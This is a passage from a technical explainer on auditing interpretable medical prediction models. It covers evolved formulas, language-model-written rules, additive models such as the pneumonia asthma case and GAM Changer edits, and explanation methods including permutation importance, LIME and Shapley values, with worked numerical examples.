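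A readable score can also predict the wrong thing. Johns Hopkins hospitals use an 18-item score to estimate the risk that a patient will fall, which is again an outcome and not a diagnosis. Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, recalculated its weights, requiring that more serious levels of certain risk factors receive no fewer points than milder ones. Patients fell in only 498 of 54,207 stays, and nurses act to prevent falls in the patients they worry about. The researchers therefore labelled patients mainly by the preventive measures they received, such as bed alarms and constant observation. Patients counted as high-risk if they received at least six such measures in each three-day window for half their stay.

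The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but it largely measures agreement with what nurses did. Nurses record the score and the preventive measures together, so some of that agreement is probably circular. The "low-risk" group still included 108 stays with a fall, compared with 221 in the high-risk group. The weights are easy to read, but they mostly describe which patients prompted staff to act.

### Formulas that evolve

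Genetic programming searches for a formula by generating candidates, scoring them on the training patients, making altered copies of the better ones, and repeating this many times. Nobody needs to decide in advance whether to add two inputs, multiply them or compare them with a cut-off.

Cartesian genetic programming stores each formula as a numbered grid. The inputs come first, followed by nodes that each apply one operation to the contents of two earlier positions. A final number states which position supplies the output. Here is an invented example for Parkinson's disease, in which patients tap a finger and thumb together:

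| Position | Content | Active? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Taps per second | Yes |
| 1 | Finger opening in centimetres | Yes |
| 2 | Longest pause in seconds | Yes |
| 3 | Age in years | No |
| 4 | Position 0 × position 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Position 3 + position 2 | No |
| 6 | Position 2 ÷ position 4 | Yes |
| 7 | Position 5 − position 0 | No |
| Output | Position 6 | |

To read the classifier, the auditor starts at the output and works backwards. Position 6 divides the longest pause by the result of position 4, which multiplies speed by opening. The formula is therefore longest pause ÷ (speed × opening). Age appears in the grid but has no effect, because no path leads from it to the output.

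Someone who taps five times a second with an opening of 6 cm and a longest pause of 0.3 seconds scores 0.3 ÷ (5 × 6), or 0.01. Someone who taps twice a second with an opening of 4 cm and a longest pause of 0.8 seconds scores 0.8 ÷ (2 × 4), or 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the classifier assigns only the second person to the Parkinson's group. Readers can also see from the formula, but not from an accuracy figure, that the program would divide by zero for a patient who cannot tap at all, and they can ask what it returns in that case.

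Mutation replaces a few of the grid's numbers at random. If position 4 switches its second source from opening to age, the formula changes. A change to position 5 has no immediate effect, but it will affect the formula if a later mutation moves the output to position 7. In a common scheme called 1+4, the program makes four mutated copies of the current grid and keeps the best of the five grids.

*Classification of Resting-State fMRI using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2019) used this method to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people by their brain scans. Each grid had fifty nodes and only the four basic arithmetic operations. The program trained on 70% of each group, with 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and stopped after 15,000 iterations. The researchers ran it ten times for each combination of inputs and stored every winning formula. *Towards Monitoring Parkinson's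 Disease Following Drug Treatment* (2019) describes the same settings for distinguishing participants who took the drug modafinil from a control group.

Stephen Smith, an engineer, developed a variant of Cartesian genetic programming in which a node finds its sources by their characteristics rather than by their position in the grid. In *Cartesian Genetic Programming and its Application to Medical Diagnosis* (2011), Smith applied it to Parkinson's disease and to breast cancer on mammograms, and considered the results encouraging enough for clinical trials. Smith and Michael Lones also used it to distinguish types of thyroid disease. Part of the appeal was that a clinician could learn from the evolved classifier which measurements separated the groups. The grid shows this for one formula, but another run may produce a different formula.

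Evolved algorithms have also been used to monitor patients at home after diagnosis. *Human-Competitive Awards 2018* (2018) describes a gold-prize system from ClearSky in which people with Parkinson's disease wear movement sensors. An evolved algorithm measures the involuntary movements that the drug levodopa can cause, so that a doctor can adjust the dose.

#### A formula for resistant hypertension

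Evolved formulas tend to grow unless something limits their size. *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes FEAT, a symbolic regression program, meaning that it searches for a formula's structure as well as its numbers. FEAT evolves conditions and other transformations of the inputs and combines them in a logistic regression. It creates new candidates by inserting, deleting or changing parts, or by exchanging parts between two formulas. To keep the formulas small, it favours those that no other candidate beats on both accuracy and size. The researchers then choose the one with the smallest error on patients set aside for validation.

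One task was to find patients whose records suggested treatment-resistant hypertension, meaning high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs. Doctors should test such patients for primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder. The program trained on 899 patients and produced this model:

| Input or condition | Weight |
|---|---|
| More than one visit while on three or more blood-pressure drugs | 1.33 |
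| Average systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg | 0.95 |
| Variation between years in the number of visits while on two drugs | −0.52 |
| A median of at least 1.25 visits a year while on four or more drugs | 0.49 |
| More than 40 mentions of hypertension in the notes | 0.42 |
| Highest blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL | 0.40 |

Most of this is easy to check. The drug counts are close to the definition of the condition, which is acceptable because the purpose is to find patients who already have it. The number of mentions in the notes depends on how much staff write and copy, so another hospital might need a different cut-off. The third input has a name, but few clinicians would know what to expect of it.

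The model's use of calcium was a surprise, and was easy to notice because the model was short. La Cava and colleagues found that patients with resistant hypertension were more likely to have had a high calcium reading. High readings also went with more days on thiazide diuretics, a group of blood-pressure drugs that can raise calcium. The researchers suspect that calcium helped to identify patients who were on intensive treatment or had an overactive parathyroid gland, which raises calcium and is associated with hypertension. If the first explanation is right, calcium partly reflects prescribing, and its meaning will change at a hospital that uses fewer thiazides.

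Because it was so short, the model also wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or chronic kidney disease. A larger logistic regression gave these patients lower scores because it used creatinine and heart-failure codes. Readers cannot tell from the six conditions that these inputs are missing. They have to examine the errors, which cluster in patients who share a diagnosis.

### Rules that a language model writes

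In a more recent approach, a large language model takes over the part of mutation. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, describe a system that produces an ordinary computer program of conditions or points. (Rules that software extracts from an already trained black box are a separate matter, because they only imitate it.) The system works in five steps:

1. A statistical program summarises each input in the training data and its association with the outcome.
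2. The language model receives the task and the names of the inputs, without the data. For each input, it states the expected effect, a medical reason, a possible cut-off and its confidence.
3. Using both summaries, the language model writes a first set of rules.
4. It then receives a sample of wrongly classified training patients, including some whom the latest change made wrong, and proposes a small edit. The system repeats this step and keeps every working version.
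5. The system picks the version that did best on separate validation patients.

The finished program makes its predictions without the language model, so the same patient always gets the same answer. In one example from a critical-care database, the first version had a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.15. Later edits reduced the false alarms, and the system chose the tenth version (v9). An auditor can see which edit introduced a cut-off and which errors prompted it, which few other training methods allow.

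Each branch also has a comment giving a medical reason for it. Readers need to be cautious with these comments, because the language model writes the condition and its justification together and could probably give a plausible reason for the opposite condition too. The automatic checks cover the program's syntax and form, not its medical content. A better test is to ignore the comment, count the patients who reach the branch and compare their outcomes with the prediction. The count also reveals branches that no patient can reach.

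Readable rules can also be poor classifiers. Xu and colleagues had seven language-model configurations write rules to detect depression from blood measurements, and compared the rules by F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are right. GPT-5.5's rules had the highest F1, 0.664, with a sensitivity of 0.899 and a specificity of 0.192. Half the test patients had depression, so labelling everyone as depressed would have scored 0.667. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max wrote rules from the same data with more balanced sensitivity and specificity. The choice of language model therefore affects which patients the rules miss, so an auditor should record it along with the training data.

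### When reading is not enough

Length is the most obvious obstacle to reading a model. La Cava and colleagues' formula for resistant hypertension had 11 components, compared with 67 for a decision tree and 130 for a logistic regression that could drop inputs. All three are readable in principle. A practical test is to give clinicians the model and a few patient cases, and ask whether raising one input would raise or lower each prediction. If they cannot tell, the model is too long for them, whatever its type. Another sign of excess length is terms that an auditor can delete without changing any prediction, which evolved formulas often contain.

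A short formula may also depend on inputs that nobody can explain. The mammogram score is transparent if a radiologist judges whether a mass is irregular. If a neural network makes that judgement, the score's arithmetic is still clear, but a black box makes the most important decision. The inventory of inputs shows this when it lists software as the recorder of a value. The auditor can then compare the software's values with a specialist's on the same images, or check whether a software update changes them.

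Correlated inputs are harder to spot, because nothing in the formula looks wrong. Creatinine and urea both rise when the kidneys fail, so a training program may use either and leave out the other. An input's absence from a formula is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Ustun and Rudin note that redundant inputs can produce several equally good scores. In La Cava and colleagues' larger logistic regression, some of the most influential inputs, such as the lowest HDL cholesterol, had no intuitive link to resistant hypertension. When the researchers took the correlations into account, drug counts and blood pressure became the most influential. If an input is redundant, retraining without it hardly changes the AUC, and another input gains weight.

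Genetic programming starts from random choices, so two runs on the same patients can produce different formulas. An auditor should ask for the formulas from every run and count how many have each input active. An input active in nine of ten formulas deserves more confidence than one active in only two, although correlated inputs may replace each other from run to run. Comparing predictions also helps, because formulas that look different may agree on nearly every patient.

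Accuracy figures also vary between runs. In *Euclidean Space Data Projection Classifier with Cartesian Genetic Programming (CGP)*, Wong, Lenin and colleagues evolved classifiers for three medical datasets and reported both the best and the average of ten runs. For diabetes, the best test accuracy was 77.9% and the average 71.1%; for heart disease, they were 85.9% and 80.2%. They used the best runs to compare their classifiers with other methods, which favours the evolved classifiers because a hospital cannot choose a formula by its result on future patients. Maurya, Kushwaha and Prakash conclude in a literature survey that genetic programming outperforms other classifiers in medicine, but the published accuracies they surveyed may also come from best runs.

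A rule based on a handful of patients can look as authoritative as one based on thousands. Xu and colleagues found that rules from small training sets varied more when the language model had only statistics, or no evidence at all, than when it also had medical knowledge. The simplest safeguard is to print the number of patients beside every rule, leaf or point. Even among the 5,427 recordings used for 2HELPS2B, Struck and colleagues list only 77 with a pattern faster than 2 per second, and the share of these with seizures could plausibly have been anywhere from 32% to 53%.

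## Reading and correcting additive models

An additive model replaces the fixed points of a point score with a curve for each input, so the risk can stay level until age 50 and then climb, or rise at both high and low body temperatures. The best-known audit of such a model examined one that predicts death from pneumonia. That model is prognostic, since every patient already had the diagnosis, but diagnostic classifiers trained on hospital records can have the same faults.

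### How training builds the curves

An additive model with pair terms has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of the outcome, β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone, and fⱼ is the curve for input j. Each pair term in the last sum depends on two inputs jointly and can be drawn as a coloured grid. The training program shifts every term so that its average over the training patients is zero. A positive value therefore means a higher risk than average, and a negative value a lower one.

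InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, which documents an open-source software package, outlines how an explainable boosting machine builds its curves from small trees. With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

1. The program gives every patient the baseline probability, say 10%, and calculates the errors: +0.90 for a patient who died and −0.10 for one who survived.
2. It fits a small tree to these errors using one input only. If 14% of patients aged 70 or over died and 6% of younger ones, the average errors are +0.04 and −0.04, so the program raises the age curve slightly above 70 and lowers it slightly below.
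3. It updates the predictions and moves to the next input, which can explain only the errors that remain.
4. After the last input it returns to the first, and it continues until the predictions for a separate set of patients stop improving.
5. It then freezes the curves, ranks the possible pairs of inputs by how well they would explain the remaining errors, and fits the best few pairs in the same way.

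Because each training step is very small, the order of the inputs hardly matters, and the model spreads the effect across inputs that carry similar information. The finished model doesn't use the trees, because each curve is stored as a table where the program looks up the patient's value.

Developers repeat the training on many random samples of the patients to see how much a curve depends on which patients are in the data. The final curve is the average across samples, and the spread between them gives an error bar at each point. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, point out that this method takes a lot of computing and has only a heuristic justification. Their version averages the trees instead of summing them, which lets them derive confidence intervals mathematically. The proofs assume that the outcome is a sum of separate curves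 plus random noise. Neither kind of error bar reveals treatment confounding, because a pattern caused by hospitals' usual practice will be present in every sample.

### From curves to a probability

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model to predict death from pneumonia. About 10% of the patients died, which corresponds to a baseline log-odds of −2.197. The model's age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and at +0.35 for those aged 86, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If all the other terms are zero, the predictions are:

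| Patient | Sum | Log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on every term | −2.197 | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Under 50 | −2.197 − 0.27 | −2.467 | 7.8% |
| Aged 86 | −2.197 + 0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Aged 86, temperature above 41.5 °C | −2.197 + 0.35 + 1 | −0.847 | 30.0% |

An auditor can check any prediction this way and see which terms contributed most. Here the fever contributes more than the age difference between a patient under 50 and one aged 86.

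### The asthma rule

The data for this model came from a 1990s project in which Pittsburgh researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight methods, training each on 9,847 patients and testing it on the other 4,352.

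One method was a rule learner, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). It generated many rules, such as one that predicted high risk if systolic blood pressure was below 60, and kept the set with the lowest weighted total of errors. In one version, a death among patients labelled low-risk counted 30 times as much as a survivor labelled high-risk. That version's rules labelled 1,521 test patients low-risk, and 15 of them died.

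The program also learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team asked its doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble early, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care. Because they received such prompt and aggressive treatment, they died less often than other patients.

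This is treatment confounding, although the explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, since none of the inputs recorded how quickly a patient received care. If the model had been used as planned, its low-risk rating could have led doctors to send patients with asthma home, away from the treatment that had kept their risk low. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that, because their data covered only inpatients, they had to assume that patients who did well in hospital would do equally well at home.

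The project had also trained a neural network, with eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Caruana and colleagues were certain that it had learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have dealt with that, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without those patients, but it could not find out what else the network had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home. The team therefore chose logistic regression, where it could change the weight for asthma directly.

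The loss of accuracy was small for these patients. Caruana and colleagues put the network's AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression, though on another pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Cooper and colleagues compared the death rates among patients each model predicted would survive, and found that the rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

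### What the curves revealed in 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients and 46 inputs about twenty years later, with the same division into training and test patients. They repeated the training on 100 random samples, and the final model had 56 terms, including 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. They also built a model of hospital readmission, discussed below. The AUCs were:

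| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

For pneumonia, the additive models ranked patients slightly better than the two black boxes in the table, but the test set contained only 451 deaths, so differences of a few thousandths in AUC may be due to chance. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because it received age and the laboratory values as ranges that experts had defined. When the additive model received the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of its lead over logistic regression.

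The additive model's asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier and more aggressive care. The rule learner had found only the asthma pattern, so a readable model doesn't necessarily show everything another model might learn from the same data.

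The heart-rate curve had a different problem. It showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates but was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded value in that range, and 91% had a heart rate of 0 on file. The database stored a zero both when a value was normal and when the medical record didn't mention it, according to Cooper and colleagues' description. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve where it had no training patients.

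*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar trace in data on deaths in intensive care. The predicted risk dropped sharply where a measure of oxygen uptake was exactly 332. Staff rarely took this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. An additive model made of smooth curves (splines) could not represent such a narrow drop, so it bent the curve between 300 and 600 and underestimated the risk of patients who really had values in that range.

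The age curve is harder to interpret. It is flat up to 50, climbs steeply from 66 to 90 and has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the first jump, and that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. The second could also be an artefact, though auditors can easily mistake small steps in boosted curves for faults. The curve falls after 100, but the error bars there are wide enough that the risk could be constant. Training the model on patients from another period would show which of these details persist.

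The model also has target leakage, which doesn't appear in any curve but which an inventory of the inputs would reveal. According to Cooper and colleagues, the findings in the database are the most abnormal ones from the first 48 hours in hospital, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone has only the findings available at that point.

### Removing or redrawing a term

Because the terms are separate, an editor can change one without changing the others. Deleting a term sets its contribution to zero for every patient. The editor can also redraw part of a term's curve by flattening it, joining two points with a straight line, or changing it as little as possible so that it only rises or only falls.

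Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool for making such edits on screen, called GAM Changer. With physicians, they used it on the pneumonia model and on a model of sepsis in 26,564 children:

| Model | Unexpected pattern | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Risk falls after the age of 100 | Keep it at the level of slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia | Risk jumps between 86 and 87 | Draw a straight line from 81 to 87 |
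| Pneumonia | Asthma lowers the risk | Delete the term |
| Sepsis | Risk dips between 39.4 and 40.0 °C | Flatten the curve |
| Sepsis | Risk falls when blood pressure is extremely low | Keep it at its level before the fall |
| Sepsis | Risk fluctuates as breathing gets faster | Make the smallest change that removes every fall |

The physician in the sepsis project thought the temperature curve might dip because doctors wait to see whether a fever responds to drugs. The group rejected a straight line for the breathing curve because it would have removed a plateau at moderately fast rates. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without having sepsis, so the plateau probably contained useful information.

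These edits favor false alarms over missed cases, but the opposite might be better for another disease. The edits also don't change the label. The sepsis model was trained to predict which children had received treatment for sepsis, so the edited model still partly predicts what doctors did.

### Testing the repair

An editor should first look at the patients whom a change affects, because an overall score doesn't show who they are or how their predictions changed. The edit for patients over 100 lowered the pneumonia model's accuracy by only 0.0004. It affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the tool, but it changed the prediction for two of them from survival to death, although they had survived. The 28 were also disproportionately women.

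Leaving asthma out before training could lead the model to assign some of its effect to correlated inputs such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, where the error is harder to recognise. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana therefore recommends training with every suspect input and editing the model afterwards. The documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* similarly recommends waiting until after training to force a curve to rise or fall, because a constraint during training can push the effect into a correlated input and hide the problem.

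Editing a trained model removes only the part of an effect in the edited term. After deleting the asthma term, an auditor can compare predictions for patients with and without asthma who have similar ages and measurements. If those with asthma still receive lower predicted risks, other terms contain some of the error. Training a second model without the asthma input can help find these terms, because the curves that change most are the likely substitutes. Pair terms need a separate check because editing an input's curve doesn't change the pair terms that include that input.

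The training method also affects where such an effect appears. Chang and colleagues trained one version of the explainable boosting machine that took the inputs in turn and a "greedy" version that always chose the most useful input next. On data about reoffending, the two were almost equally accurate, but the greedy version showed little or no effect of race, possibly because it had assigned that effect to correlated inputs. InterpretML has included some greedy steps by default since February 2024, and its developers warn that these can change the curves. An auditor should therefore record the software version and settings, and could retrain without the greedy steps for comparison.

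Removing an input can also harm one group more than others. When Chang and colleagues removed sex from a model that predicted income, the mismatch between predictions and outcomes rose by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

An edit also changes calibration, meaning how well the predicted risks match the observed ones. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and the term is −0.36 for them and +0.04 for everyone else. With the baseline of −2.197 and all other terms at zero, the predicted risks are:

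| Asthma term | With asthma | Without asthma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 7.2% | 10.4% | 10.1% |
| Deleted | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Redrawn to +0.36 for patients with asthma | 13.7% | 10.4% | 10.7% |

If 7.2% of the patients with asthma died, both edited models overestimate their risk in the hospital's data. The edit is meant to do this, because the low death rate depended on treatment. The editor could lower the baseline to bring the average back to 10.1%, but this would reduce the predicted risk of everyone without asthma for no medical reason.

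The old data therefore can't show whether the repair is right. Deleting the term gives patients with asthma an average risk, and Wang and colleagues accept that these patients' true risk may be higher. Data on patients treated at home would help, and Ambrosino and colleagues planned to test their rules on such data. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* defined five risk classes using the same 14,199 inpatients and included a check on 2,287 inpatients and outpatients. Even comparing inpatients with outpatients is imperfect, because doctors choose whom to send home.

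The right edit also depends on who will use the model. An insurer who wants to forecast deaths under current care should keep the asthma term, because patients with asthma die less often under that care. An emergency doctor needs to know what would happen without admission, so the same term is dangerous for that doctor. In Caruana's view, neither the data nor the model is right or wrong in itself.

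Editing can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues tested their tool with seven data scientists, using a model of loan repayment. The participants disagreed about whether to correct the same unexpected curve, and one worried that anyone could "just add whatever relationship they want". The tool records every edit, lets users note their reasons, and can restore earlier versions. An auditor should ask for this history and the unedited model.

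### A model with 4,456 terms

The size of an additive model can limit how thoroughly a person can read it. Caruana and colleagues trained their readmission model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, which is again an outcome rather than a diagnosis. The model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, and its AUC was almost the same as that of boosted trees. At one minute per term, an auditor would need about 74 hours to look at every curve and grid once.

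Caruana and colleagues listed the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients, rather than going through the whole model. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, all six were drugs, including several for cancer and one for the nausea that chemotherapy causes. A doctor can understand that list at once, but more than two thirds of the increase in log-odds comes from terms that are not on it. The six terms add 1.54, while getting from the average risk of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.9.

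Some terms are also hard to interpret separately. For another patient, the four terms that contributed most were the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 months and in the last 3 months. One more stay this week would change all four, so no single curve shows its full effect.

Sorting the terms by importance makes a model easier to audit, since a few terms usually account for most of the predictions. But a term that matters greatly for a small group of patients can rank low when its importance is averaged over all patients. Caruana and colleagues suggest combining several measures, including the largest contribution that a term makes for any patient. That would help the auditor find a rare but decisive term, but not a harmful effect split into small contributions from dozens of correlated inputs.

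## Finding which inputs a neural network or support vector machine uses

Nobody in the 1990s pneumonia project could find the asthma pattern by reading the neural network's weights. People audit such a model by running it on data from chosen patients and observing how its predictions change. The methods below assume named inputs, such as temperature or lactate. Some also work on X-rays, with patches of the image as the inputs, but this raises additional problems.

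### Support vector machines

A support vector machine calculates a score for each new patient x:

s(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training patients. For training patient i, yᵢ is +1 if the patient had the condition and −1 if not, and the kernel K(xᵢ, x) measures how similar that patient is to the new one. Training sets the constant b and each patient's influence αᵢ, which lies between zero and a limit the developer chooses. Patients with an influence above zero are the support vectors, and the others don't affect the score. If the score is positive, the model classifies the new patient as having the condition. Developers who want a probability often feed the score into a small logistic regression, as Guldogan, Yagin and colleagues (2026) did for sepsis in *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics*.

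With a linear kernel, the similarity of two patients is the sum of the products of their inputs, Σ xᵢₚ xₚ, where p runs over the inputs. The formula then simplifies to

s(x) = Σ wₚ xₚ + b, with wₚ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢₚ

Each input now has a single weight, which an auditor can read like a logistic regression coefficient. The weights are comparable only if the inputs share a scale. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming*, a study outside medicine, put two colour signals on a common scale before training and then compared their squared weights, which were 1 and 0.0045.

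The most common curved kernel is the radial basis function, K(xᵢ, x) = e^(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two patients across all inputs and γ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. Because all inputs contribute to the same distance, the effect of one input depends on the others, and the sum over stored patients cannot be reduced to one weight per input.

A model with only two training patients is enough to show the difference. Suppose the inputs are temperature and heart rate, in standard deviations from the average. The ill patient has values of 1 and 2, and the healthy patient −1 and 0. Training with a linear kernel gives both patients an influence of 0.25, so the weight for temperature is 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The weight for heart rate is also 0.5, and b is −0.5. With a radial kernel and γ = 0.5, both influences are about 1.02 and b is 0. For a new patient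 with a heart rate of 2, the scores are:

| Temperature of new patient | Linear kernel | Radial kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.62 |

Under the linear kernel, each step in temperature adds 0.5 to the score. Under the radial kernel, the first step brings the new patient closer to the stored ill patient and raises the score, but the next step moves the new patient past the stored one and lowers the score, so a higher fever makes the patient look healthier. More training patients would probably correct this, but the effect of temperature would still depend on which stored patients were nearby.

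### Small neural networks

A weight in a neural network does not have a fixed effect on the prediction. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, temperature and heart rate, and two hidden units. The first unit computes max(0, temperature + heart rate − 1), and the second computes max(0, temperature − 1). The output is the first result minus twice the second.

For a patient with a heart rate of 2, temperatures of 0, 1 and 2 give outputs of 1, 2 and 1. For a patient with a heart rate of −1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 does not change the output, because both units stay at zero. Temperature has a weight of 1 in both units, yet raising it can increase the output, decrease it or leave it unchanged. A reader can work this out for two units, but not for a network as large as the one in the pneumonia project.

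### Tools that need only predictions

Auditors can use the following tools on either type of model, usually in this order:

| Tool | What it measures | What the auditor needs besides predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much worse the predictions become when one input is shuffled | Patients with correct labels |
| Partial dependence | The average prediction at each value of one input | Patients, without labels |
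| LIME | Which inputs move the prediction for patients close to one patient | That patient's data and typical values of each input |
| SHAP | Each input's share of the gap between one patient's prediction and the average | A background group of patients |
| Rule extraction | How a simpler model would reproduce the predictions | Many patients, real or invented |

None of these methods requires the model's weights, so they can work on a secret model if the vendor lets the auditor submit invented patient records in bulk. Shuffling each of 40 inputs once for 5,000 patients takes 200,000 predictions, so a screen on which a nurse enters one patient at a time is of little use.

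#### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's average error when an auditor randomly shuffles the values of one input, such as lactate, among patients and leaves the rest of each record unchanged. If shuffling lactate lowers the AUC from 0.88 to 0.80 and shuffling sex lowers it to 0.879, the model depends far more on lactate. As Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, the result does not show the direction of an input's effect, any threshold in that effect, or how the input interacts with others.

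Partial dependence supplies the direction. The auditor sets the age of every patient to 40, averages the predictions, then does the same for 41, 42 and so on:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(patient i with input j set to v)

For an additive model without pair terms, this calculation on the log-odds scale reproduces the model's own curve, up to a constant. For a network, it can hide effects that differ between patients. If a drug raises the predicted risk by ten points in men and lowers it by ten in women, the curve for a group with equal numbers of each is flat. Drawing one curve per patient, a variant called individual conditional expectation, would show the two groups.

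#### LIME

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a black box. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which builds a surrogate around a single prediction. LIME makes altered copies of one patient's data and obtains the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a short weighted sum to those predictions, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

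LIME's result depends on how wide a neighbourhood counts as "close to the patient". In the radial example above, a narrow neighbourhood below a temperature of 1 gives temperature a positive weight, and one above 1 gives it a negative weight. A line fitted to all three scores has a slope of only about 0.04, so a wide neighbourhood makes temperature look irrelevant. An auditor should repeat LIME with several widths and check how well the weighted sum matches the model's predictions at each width.

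#### Shapley values

SHAP, which Cho and colleagues used on discharge notes, takes its formula from game theory, where the formula serves to split a team's winnings among the players. Imagine that the model learns the patient's inputs one at a time. Each input receives the change in the prediction when it joins, and the Shapley value averages these changes over every possible order. For input i among N inputs,

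φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is a set of inputs already known, |S| is their number, and v(S) is the prediction when only those are known.

Suppose the predicted risk is 0.10 with neither input known, 0.30 with A, 0.20 with B and 0.60 with both:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
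| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' heart-disease example, the type of chest pain lowered one patient's predicted risk by 0.15, while the slope of a segment of the heart trace raised it by 0.14. These two effects nearly cancel, so neither would be visible from the sum alone.

With 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets, so most software estimates the Shapley values from a sample. It also needs a way to fill in the unknown inputs, since a network needs a value for every input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) compares two methods. The interventional method uses values from other patients, whether or not they fit the known inputs. It never credits an input that the model ignores, but it creates combinations that no patient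 could have. The conditional method uses values that fit the known inputs. It avoids impossible combinations but can credit an input the model never uses, because that input helps to predict another one. The interventional method is therefore better for an auditor checking whether the model uses a patient's postcode directly, while the conditional method is better for checking whether information about the postcode reaches the prediction through other inputs.

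Duplicated inputs cause further trouble. Suppose the records also contain C, an exact copy of B, perhaps the same laboratory value in different units. Under the conditional method, whichever copy comes first gets the credit and the other gets nothing. Over the six possible orders:

- A comes before both copies in two orders, for a credit of 0.20, and after at least one of them in four, for a credit of 0.40. Its average is 0.333.
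- B is the first copy in three orders. It receives 0.30 in the one where it follows A and 0.10 in the two where it precedes A. Its average is 0.083.
- C also receives 0.083.

B's credit has fallen from 0.20 to 0.083, and the two copies' combined credit is only 0.167, although the predictions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas and note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different figures.

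Medical records contain many inputs that nearly duplicate one another. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* warns that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between creatinine and eGFR, a measure of kidney function that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. Dividing credit can also hide a leak, because ten billing codes for sepsis may each receive a small credit and all rank below age. Auditors can guard against this by shuffling or crediting related inputs as a group.

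Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated exactly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an input can be relevant to a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero, while an irrelevant input has a nonzero one. A relevant input can get a zero when its effects cancel out. For example, if B lowers the predicted risk by 0.10 when it is added first and raises it by 0.10 when it is added after A, its average effect is zero. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are in medical models.

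#### Extracted rules and nomograms

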